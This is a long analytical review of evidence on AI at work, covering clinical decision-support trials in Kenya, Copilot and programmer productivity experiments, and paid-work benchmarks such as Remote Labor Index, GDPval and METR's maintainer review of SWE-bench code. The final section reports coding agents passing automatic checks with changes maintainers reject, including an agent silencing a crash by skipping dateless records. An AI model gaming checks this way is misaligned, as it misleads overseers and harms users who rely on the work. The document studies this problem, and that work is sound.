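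*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the introduction of an AI decision-support tool in 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave access to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. The study covers 39,849 visits. For 5,666 of these visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in visits where the clinician had access to it.

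| Type of error | Approximate rate without AI | Reduction in first month | Reduction in next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 4% | 13% |

Penda's managers had noticed that many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved, and they called the share of such visits the "left in red" rate. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At the start it was 35% to 40% in each, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving hardly any more of them than clinicians who could not. Between the two periods, Penda began coaching clinicians individually to use the tool, appointed respected colleagues as champions, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in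 the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

Coaching probably helped, but in the later period clinicians also had a faster tool and more practice. During the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool often replied too slowly to be useful because so many people were now using it at once. Engineers then cut the average reply time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. However, both the coaching and the repairs concern organisational fit, and the model stayed the same throughout.

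During the first month, AI Consult produced several red alerts for an infant with low oxygen, recommending reassessment and oxygen. The infant died. At that time the alerts did not appear reliably on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. This is a serious weakness because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. After eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other reported not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

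Among patients whose clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that judged its AI by patient retention might therefore reward overprescribing.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed an evaluation in two Nigerian clinics that does not rely on notes alone. Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Clinic physicians examined and treated the same patients, and judged the plans without knowing which version had AI help. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common conditions. This design can reveal when a revised plan only reads better.

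### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A larger test of AI Consult's effect on patients began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the clinician was in.

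Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows a reliable effect.

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. As in the example of Klarna's ratings, the AI group could do better in every clinic and still do worse overall if more of its patients attended clinics where treatment fails more often.

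Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated a smaller benefit, about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which the trial could not distinguish from none. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who says AI Consult led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Such cases can be real and important but too rare to change an average over 14 days.

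The trial's other results suggest why the benefit was small. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so a weak model is not the obvious explanation. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 72%. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody offered extra incentives to use the tool. Notes were again better in the AI group, with higher ratings for diagnosis and treatment plans.

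There was also little room for improvement, because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool, since about half of Penda's clinicians had used it for the previous eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that these clinicians began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If the trial assigned clinicians to groups afresh, it was partly comparing current users with former ones.

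The trial tested what happens when a well-run clinic network makes this tool available and leaves the decisions to clinicians. It does not isolate any one of the three causes of failure. A third group with coaching would have shown whether ignored alerts were the main obstacle.

### Can the frameworks predict failure?

*The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* describes CFIR as a way to "predict or explain" what helps and hinders implementation, and Greenhalgh and colleagues wanted NASSS to help predict a programme's success. The evidence is mostly explanatory, however. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework* (Kirk, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) found 26 studies that had made meaningful use of CFIR. Fourteen used it only to guide data analysis, and only 11 looked at any outcome.

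According to the NASSS framework, programmes with complexity in several domains rarely become part of ordinary care. This claim came from six case studies, and the researchers who rated the complexity also knew how the programmes were going. Researchers still need to test NASSS ratings, like Heeks's gaps, on projects whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

A framework can also shape what a study finds. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* used the seven NASSS domains to organise both its interview questions and its results. Interviewers who ask about seven kinds of barrier will probably hear about all seven, and the resulting list does not show which one would stop the project.

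Penda had good software, an established quality programme, managers who supported AI Consult and clinicians who helped to design it, so Penda would score well on most of CFIR's domains. Yet AI Consult changed treatment little in its first month, because replies were slow and clinicians ignored warnings. CFIR has places to record both problems, but Penda found them by following clinicians around and reading the logs.

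Narrower findings may predict results better than the frameworks do. Korom and colleagues cite earlier research showing that clinicians follow advice more often when it appears automatically than when they have to ask for it. That finding, which dates from 2005 or earlier, gave Penda reason to expect problems with its first version, in which clinicians had to press a button for advice. The frameworks are still useful as a list of things to check before a pilot.

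### What a business pilot could copy

The easiest practice to copy is choosing the main outcome before the pilot starts. Agweyu and colleagues had results for notes, prescribing, satisfaction, costs and treatment failure. They could have reported that AI greatly improved clinical records if they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards. The goals of MD Anderson's Watson project, by contrast, shifted until nobody could tell whether the project had met them.

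The chosen outcome also has to be common enough to measure. If 2% of the manufacturer's contracts lead to a dispute and a three-month pilot covers 100 contracts, the company should expect only two disputes, too few to detect an effect even if the tool prevented half of them. It would do better to count something more frequent that the lawyers agree matters, such as unusual terms that reach the signing stage unnoticed. The counting should be done by a lawyer who does not know which contracts went through the tool.

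Running a tool silently, as Penda and Mass General Brigham did, is an inexpensive way to test its accuracy separately from its use. The contract tool could review every draft for a month while the lawyers worked as usual, and the company could then compare the tool's warnings with the problems the lawyers had found. This would reveal misread clauses before anyone lost trust in the tool, but not whether lawyers would act on the warnings or whether the reports arrived in time to be useful.

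Once staff can see the warnings, the company can track how many they leave unresolved. This measure worked well for spotting trouble at Penda, but people can satisfy it without improving the work. A clinician can turn a red alert green by adding a sentence to the notes, and a lawyer could clear a warning by ticking a box. An occasional check by somebody outside the team would show whether the decisions had changed.

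Companies can also randomise the support they give. A firm that has already decided to buy a tool may not want to withhold it from anyone, but it rarely has enough trainers to coach every team at once. It can draw lots, at no cost, to decide which teams are coached first, and compare them with the teams still waiting.

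## Randomised experiments with workers and firms

Economists and software researchers have run randomised trials, like those used in medicine, in which some office workers, programmers or startups get an AI tool and others do not. The largest covers thousands of people. These trials measure the effect of AI much better than surveys can, but most vary only whether people have the tool, so they show how much it helped but not why it did not help more.

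### A support desk that got its assistant in stages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of generative AI in ordinary work, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. An assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant was not assigned at random.

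The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people could train the agents, and the budget capped the number of users, so some agents started months before others. Managers chose who went first and tended to choose good agents. Before getting the assistant, these agents solved 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it. Agents also improve with practice, even without AI. The apparent gain therefore shrinks as the comparison accounts for these differences in skill and experience.

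| Comparison | Apparent gain in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant against agents who never got it | about 47% |
| Agents who got it, after against before | about 25% |
| Adjusting for the month and the office | 24% |
| Adjusting also for each agent's usual performance and time in the job | 15% |

The 15% estimate could still be wrong if managers gave the tool to agents who were about to improve anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the date when the first person on an agent's team got access instead of the agent's own, because the team's date depends less on that agent's prospects. The effects on the length of chats and the number handled hardly changed. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers could not identify the control group, so they compared the pilot's users with everyone else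 who lacked the tool. The results were again similar.

Newer and less skilled agents solved about 30% more problems an hour. The best agents sped up only slightly, and the quality of their chats fell a little. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the assistant, so the assistant probably taught weaker agents what the best ones already knew. If the company had piloted the assistant with its strongest team, it would have seen almost no benefit and might have blamed the technology.

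The developer also trained the assistant on chats labelled with whether the problem was solved and how long it took, and the company judged agents on similar measures. Customer satisfaction did not change, so the extra speed did not harm customers in any way the company measured. By contrast, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help agents solve more problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. Managers who judged that tool by the quality of the conversations would have considered it a success.

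### Copilot in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a random half of them Microsoft's Copilot, built into the office software they already used, for six months. Microsoft's logs recorded how all the workers spent their time. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

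| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Change for everyone given Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents completed, by people who use Word | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

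Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. The last column estimates the effect on people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. It is in effect the average saving divided by the share of workers whom access turned into regular users, about 36%. This assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved some, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. For a company that buys licences for everyone, the average of 1.3 hours, or 11% of email time, is the better planning figure.

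Dillon and colleagues explain the pattern by coordination. Workers can change how they handle their own email, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it, and the typical worker in the trial had one close colleague with Copilot. People may also have held more useful meetings, so that the effects cancelled out, but there was little change in the kinds of meeting they attended. The researchers tested the coordination explanation by comparing workers with more and fewer colleagues who had Copilot, and found no clear difference. This is a weak test because even in the better-supplied teams, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. A trial that gave Copilot to whole teams at random would be a better test.

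A worker's employer was the best predictor of whether they used Copilot. People used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. The employer explained 26% of the variation in use, while workers' own habits before the trial explained 12%. All the firms had the same product, so something else about them must matter, perhaps training or management, which the researchers could not observe.

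The logs also did not record what people wrote, so we don't know whether the extra four hours without email led to better work. With these results, a company that piloted Copilot to reduce email would have been pleased, but one that wanted fewer meetings would have dropped it.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When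 they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a job takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
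| Measured result | 19% longer |

The measured slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain.

Becker and colleagues looked for reasons for the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and the projects' records, and judged five of 21 possible factors likely to have contributed. One was over-optimism about AI, which may have led people to use it where it did not help. Another was the AI's unreliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code, which points to a capability limit. They also said that the AI did not use the unwritten knowledge that people on a project share, so their individual instructions did not fully specify what they wanted. The last two factors were the size of the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, and how well the programmers knew them.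 The slowdown was greater on jobs they knew more about.

These explanations are more tentative than the main result, because the experiment randomised only access to AI. But the last one fits what happened at the support desk, where the best agents gained least. A tool's benefit depends on how well people would do the work without it. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers did a task set by the researchers, and AI made them an estimated 21% or so faster, though with a wide range of uncertainty. An engineer probably knows less about a set task than someone knows about a project they have maintained for years.

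METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task from one instruction. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten (plausible range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the other 47 (from 15% less to 9% more).

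METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

Holding back tasks that AI speeds up can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves six hours out of 20, or 30%. If the programmer keeps those four jobs out of the experiment, the results will show no saving.

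The experiment had other problems. One programmer finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and could not easily say how long a job had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% for the experiment overall, but only under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

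METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. Companies will have the same trouble if they wait until staff depend on a tool before comparing people with and without it.

### What self-reported time savings are worth

The programmers in the first trial believed AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Yet they were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Even the measured result relied on their own reports of how long they had spent on each task. People can usually say how long a task took, but surveys of how much time AI saves also require them to estimate how long it would have taken without AI, which is much harder because they never did it that way.

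The 80% of AI users who told McKinsey AI had made them more productive may therefore be right, but their answers are weak evidence. They may also be reporting that the work felt easier. Some of METR's programmers said working with AI took less effort, and most of the group kept using Cursor.

Subtracting 39 percentage points from every survey result would be just as wrong, because that error was measured in 16 people who used the tools of early 2025 on projects they knew unusually well. Records from the support desk showed real gains.

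METR still runs surveys, which METR (2026) describes as flawed but useful because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise out of reach. METR asks respondents separately how much faster AI makes them and how much more value they produce, since the two can differ a great deal. Suppose someone spends an hour using AI to build a sales dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. They might report saving nine hours, but if they would never have built it by hand, the company has spent an extra hour on a dashboard whose value depends on whether anyone looks at it.

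A company can get better figures than these from its own pilot. Staff list the tasks they expect to do in the next month, the company randomly chooses which ones they do with AI, and they record how long each one takes. As METR found, this works only if staff list all their tasks and finish them.

### Startups that learned how others had reorganised

*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning of the business schools INSEAD and Harvard, reports an experiment with 515 startups in an online training programme. The researchers gave every startup the same AI and varied what the startups knew about using it. According to Jakob Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the typical startup had four people, and each startup received AI services worth about $25,000 and weekly three-hour technical classes.

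In weekly one-hour workshops, the control group studied general business methods, such as how to test an idea on customers, while the treated group studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One of these, FazeShift, collects payments for other businesses. Normally a clerk does this by copying figures between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. If AI only drafts the clerk's emails, the clerk still does all the copying. FazeShift had AI run the whole process and pass only the unusual cases to a person.

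| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 on average, against 6.1 |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment wanted | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for staff | No change |

These are large effects for a few hours of case studies, but a typical startup should not expect 1.9 times the revenue, because the gains were largest among the top 10% of startups. Suppose that in a control group of 100 startups, 90 earn $1,000 each and ten earn $10,000 each, a total of $190,000. If the treatment raised the top ten to $27,100 each and did nothing for the other 90, total revenue would still be 1.9 times as high. The real results may be less extreme than this example.

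Revenue was also not one of the main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Their trial registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists those as the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. The March 2026 paper came out too early to include the last of these.

The startups reported their own results each week. Self-reporting is less of a problem here than it was for METR's programmers, because a founder can look up last week's revenue. The number of AI uses is less certain, since the treated founders had just spent weeks hearing about AI uses and may have been quicker to report them, although independent reviewers did remove invalid and duplicate entries. *The Mapping Problem*, on the blog thinkingaides, also points out that the researchers counted completed tasks without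 measuring their quality or the errors in them.

Nielsen concludes that profit comes from redesigning whole workflows. The experiment supports this only in part, because it randomised teaching and left the startups to decide what to change. According to the registration, the workshops also encouraged founders to build AI into their products. That changes what a company sells, which is closer to choosing a new objective than to arranging the work better. Kim and Koning (2026) later found in *AI-Native Firms* that building AI into the product, beyond adding it to existing workflows, is a main way startups grow without large teams.

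Both groups in the experiment had access to AI and technical training, so these do not explain the difference between them. Access alone can have mixed results, as Otis, Clarke and colleagues found when they gave Kenyan entrepreneurs AI assistance (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Larger companies might not gain as much from the same case studies. A founder with three colleagues can reorganise the business quickly, but at the fashion company whose scheduling tool failed, store, district and finance managers could not agree on what a good schedule was.

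### The productivity J-curve

When a company adopts a new technology and reorganises work around it, productivity usually dips before climbing above its starting point. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Part of the dip can be an accounting effect, because the time staff spend redesigning processes and learning new skills is recorded as a cost although it is really an investment. The rest is real disruption, such as running the old and new processes side by side until people trust the new one.

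McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve in US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers. The data covered AI use in 2017 and 2021, so the AI was mostly the kind that forecasts sales or inspects parts, not generative AI. In the short run, an increase of one standard deviation in a factory's AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, measured as output relative to labour, materials and equipment combined.

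This was more than an accounting effect. Factories with more AI also built up more half-finished stock, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked well, such as tracking performance and reviewing problems with staff. Over the following years, the early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger factories, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2021.

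Nobody assigned AI to these factories at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the pattern. The researchers tried to correct for this with a statistical method based on whether a lack of AI skills had held a factory back. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44%, which they say applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on those skills. Factories that lack AI skills may have other weaknesses too, so the estimate is hard to rely on even for that group. The later growth is also an average for surviving businesses, so it leaves out any that closed partly because of the early losses.

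Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, report early productivity gains from AI rather than a dip, and attribute them to knowledge that firms build up as their staff work with it. Firm size may explain some of the conflict in this literature, since McElheran and colleagues' data include many small manufacturers, while several other studies concentrate on large listed companies.

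If a pilot does follow a J-curve, whether it is judged a success can depend on when it is evaluated. Suppose a company reorganises its invoice processing around AI and gets these results.

| Period | Gain or loss per month | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | −$40,000 | −$120,000 |
| Months 4 to 6 | −$15,000 | −$165,000 |
| Months 7 to 12 | +$15,000 | −$75,000 |
| Months 13 to 24 | +$30,000 | +$285,000 |

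A review after six months would find a loss of $165,000 and no profitable month. The company would probably stop, although the project would have broken even in month 15.

A project that will never produce a gain can have the same first six months as one that eventually will, so a manager can use the J-curve to defend any failing pilot. The manager should say before the pilot starts what will improve first. If the early losses come from running two processes side by side, for example, duplicated work should fall each month. If it does not, the company has no reason to expect the upturn.

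The J-curve is also a weak explanation for poor early results from tools that leave the work arranged as before. In their first month with the tools, the support agents solved more problems and Copilot users spent less time on email. If an assistant like these has shown no benefit after six months, waiting longer is unlikely to help.

### Which causes the experiments can separate

An experiment that varies only access to a tool, like the randomised trial of AI Consult, cannot separate the three causes. The startup experiment comes closest because it kept the technology the same, but its workshops may have changed both how startups worked and what they were trying to do.

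None of these experiments gave two groups of workers the same model with different objectives. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they trained three models to predict cost, avoidable cost and illness respectively, but they compared them on past records, not in use. A company could easily run such an experiment with a language model because it can change the objective by changing the instructions.

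The manufacturer with the contract tool could randomly assign its next 400 supplier contracts to four groups of 100, using the same model throughout. The tool would write a summary for half the contracts and list departures from the company's standard terms for the other half. Within each half, the lawyers would get the reports on 100 contracts while they were still negotiating, and the reports on the other 100 only after the company had signed. The company would then count the unusual terms that the lawyers got changed before signing.

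| | Report arrives after signing | Report arrives during negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 10 | 12 |
| List of departures | 10 | 30 |

The ten terms in the left-hand column are those the lawyers find without help. Correcting the brief alone doesn't increase the number of terms found, and correcting the timing alone barely does, but correcting both triples it. An ordinary pilot of the original tool, which wrote summaries of signed contracts, would have shown no benefit over having no tool. The company might then have looked for a better model, although the one it had could already do the job.

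## Tests of AI on paid work

The contract experiment would keep the model the same and vary the brief and the timing. Researchers can also give an AI system a complete brief for a real piece of paid work, without involving the organisation, and ask experts whether the result is good enough. A distracted sponsor or a quarrel between departments can't cause a failure in such a test, so it measures capability more directly than a pilot does.

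### Projects from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed. The researchers, mainly from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a freelance hiring website. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the work the professional produced. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover supplied by the client. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

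An AI agent receives the brief and the files and submits its own version. Three people independently compare it with the professional's version and judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project passes if most of them judge that it does, and the index is the share of projects that pass.

The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but gave this up because some work, especially design work, could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Even a brief good enough for a freelancer leaves out some of what the client wants, and the judges have to fill that in.

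The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of AI work the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Clients would have paid $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set. To find out why the rest failed, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. Some of the work had more than one fault.

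| Fault | Share of AI work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Most of these failures are capability limits. If a client asks for eight minutes of video and gets eight seconds, the brief was clear and the agent did not meet it. Poor quality is harder to classify because few briefs specify how polished the result should be, but the professionals produced acceptable work without being told. The agents also had trouble checking their own work, particularly when that meant looking at a building or playing a game. They did better on sound editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

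### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 41.3%.

| Agent or model | Share of projects passed | Reported by |
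|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

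Better models explain only part of the early rise. In the first tests, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project, according to the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the results it published by July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to review the work as a demanding client would, because the first agent tended to overrate its own output. The first agent then revised the work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center changed the models and the working arrangements together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. A company that gave the same model less time and no reviewer might wrongly conclude that it could not do the job.

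The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models until its pass rate matched the human one of about 3%, then applied it to two newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which AI judges often cannot do reliably. The simulation of biased AI judges discussed earlier had to assume a size for the bias. In this test, the AI judge's pass rates were two to three times the human ones. A company that uses one AI model to grade another's work in a pilot runs the same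 risk of overstating success.

The best agent succeeds on only 41.3% of projects, even with the client's brief and files. This is good evidence that capability limits remain, but the projects lean heavily towards design, video, architecture and 3D modelling. The index also leaves out customer service, tutoring, team projects and some kinds of programming. A manufacturer choosing a tool to read contracts therefore learns little from an agent's failure at design tasks, such as drawing a convincing engagement ring.

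### Office tasks in 44 occupations

OpenAI's test is closer to ordinary office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and retail. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each one at least three times. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

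OpenAI tested the models on 220 of these tasks. Experts from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work, taking more than an hour over each comparison. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The experts rated the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so the ratings are fairly noisy.

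When the professional won, the experts' most common reason was that the AI had not fully followed the instructions. This was the main problem for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models. GPT-5 lost mostly on formatting. It could inspect a page for errors but seldom did so unasked. OpenAI fixed part of the formatting problem with a general prompt telling the model to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting them. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, cut the share of its PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

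AI work that loses a comparison with a professional's can still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing entries. They rated about half as usable but weaker than the professional's version, and another 23% as better than it. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% they called catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether AI would save an expert time. An expert working alone takes 404 minutes on average. With AI, the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's attempt, then does the whole task by hand if the attempt is not good enough. For GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons and took about 4.5 minutes per task, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. The same calculation gives these results for the other OpenAI models.

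| Model | Win rate | Expected minutes per task | Change from 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 15% longer |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 2% shorter |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 | 8% shorter |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 11% shorter |

A model has to win about 28% of the time before using it saves more time than the review takes. Below that rate, a pilot would lose time even with willing staff and a perfect brief. Even a model that never failed would need 109 minutes of review per task, so the work could get at most about 3.6 times faster unless the expert checked less. The estimate leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. It also assumes that the expert redoes the task from scratch after every failure, although about half of GPT-5's losing entries were usable.

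EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The GDPval paper's figures describe models from 2025, so there is no GDPval score to compare with Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index.

### Code that passes its tests and is still not wanted

Both tests rely on experts because designs and reports are hard to score automatically. Software looks easier. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An AI agent edits the code, and its answer counts as correct if the edited code passes a set of automatic checks.

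In 2026 METR, whose experiments timed programmers with and without AI, tested whether the projects would accept this code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 265 AI-written changes that had passed the checks, produced by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Without knowing who or what had written each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it into the project.

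Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of those. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so an AI model with a 34% approval rate would get 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have accepted about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic checks. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the automatic checks did.

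Some of the rejected changes did not solve the reported problem, and others broke something else in the project. Many worked but were longer than necessary or ignored the project's conventions. Suppose a program crashes when a customer record has no date, and the check is that it no longer crashes. An agent can pass by making the program skip every record without a date, but those customers would then be missing from the monthly report without warning.

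This is a specification mismatch in the measurement itself. The stated task is to pass the automatic checks, but the intent is a change that the maintainers can work with for years, including requirements that nobody wrote into the checks. A company that piloted a coding agent and counted passed checks could report 60 successful changes in 100 while its programmers were accepting 30 and spending their time reviewing the rest.

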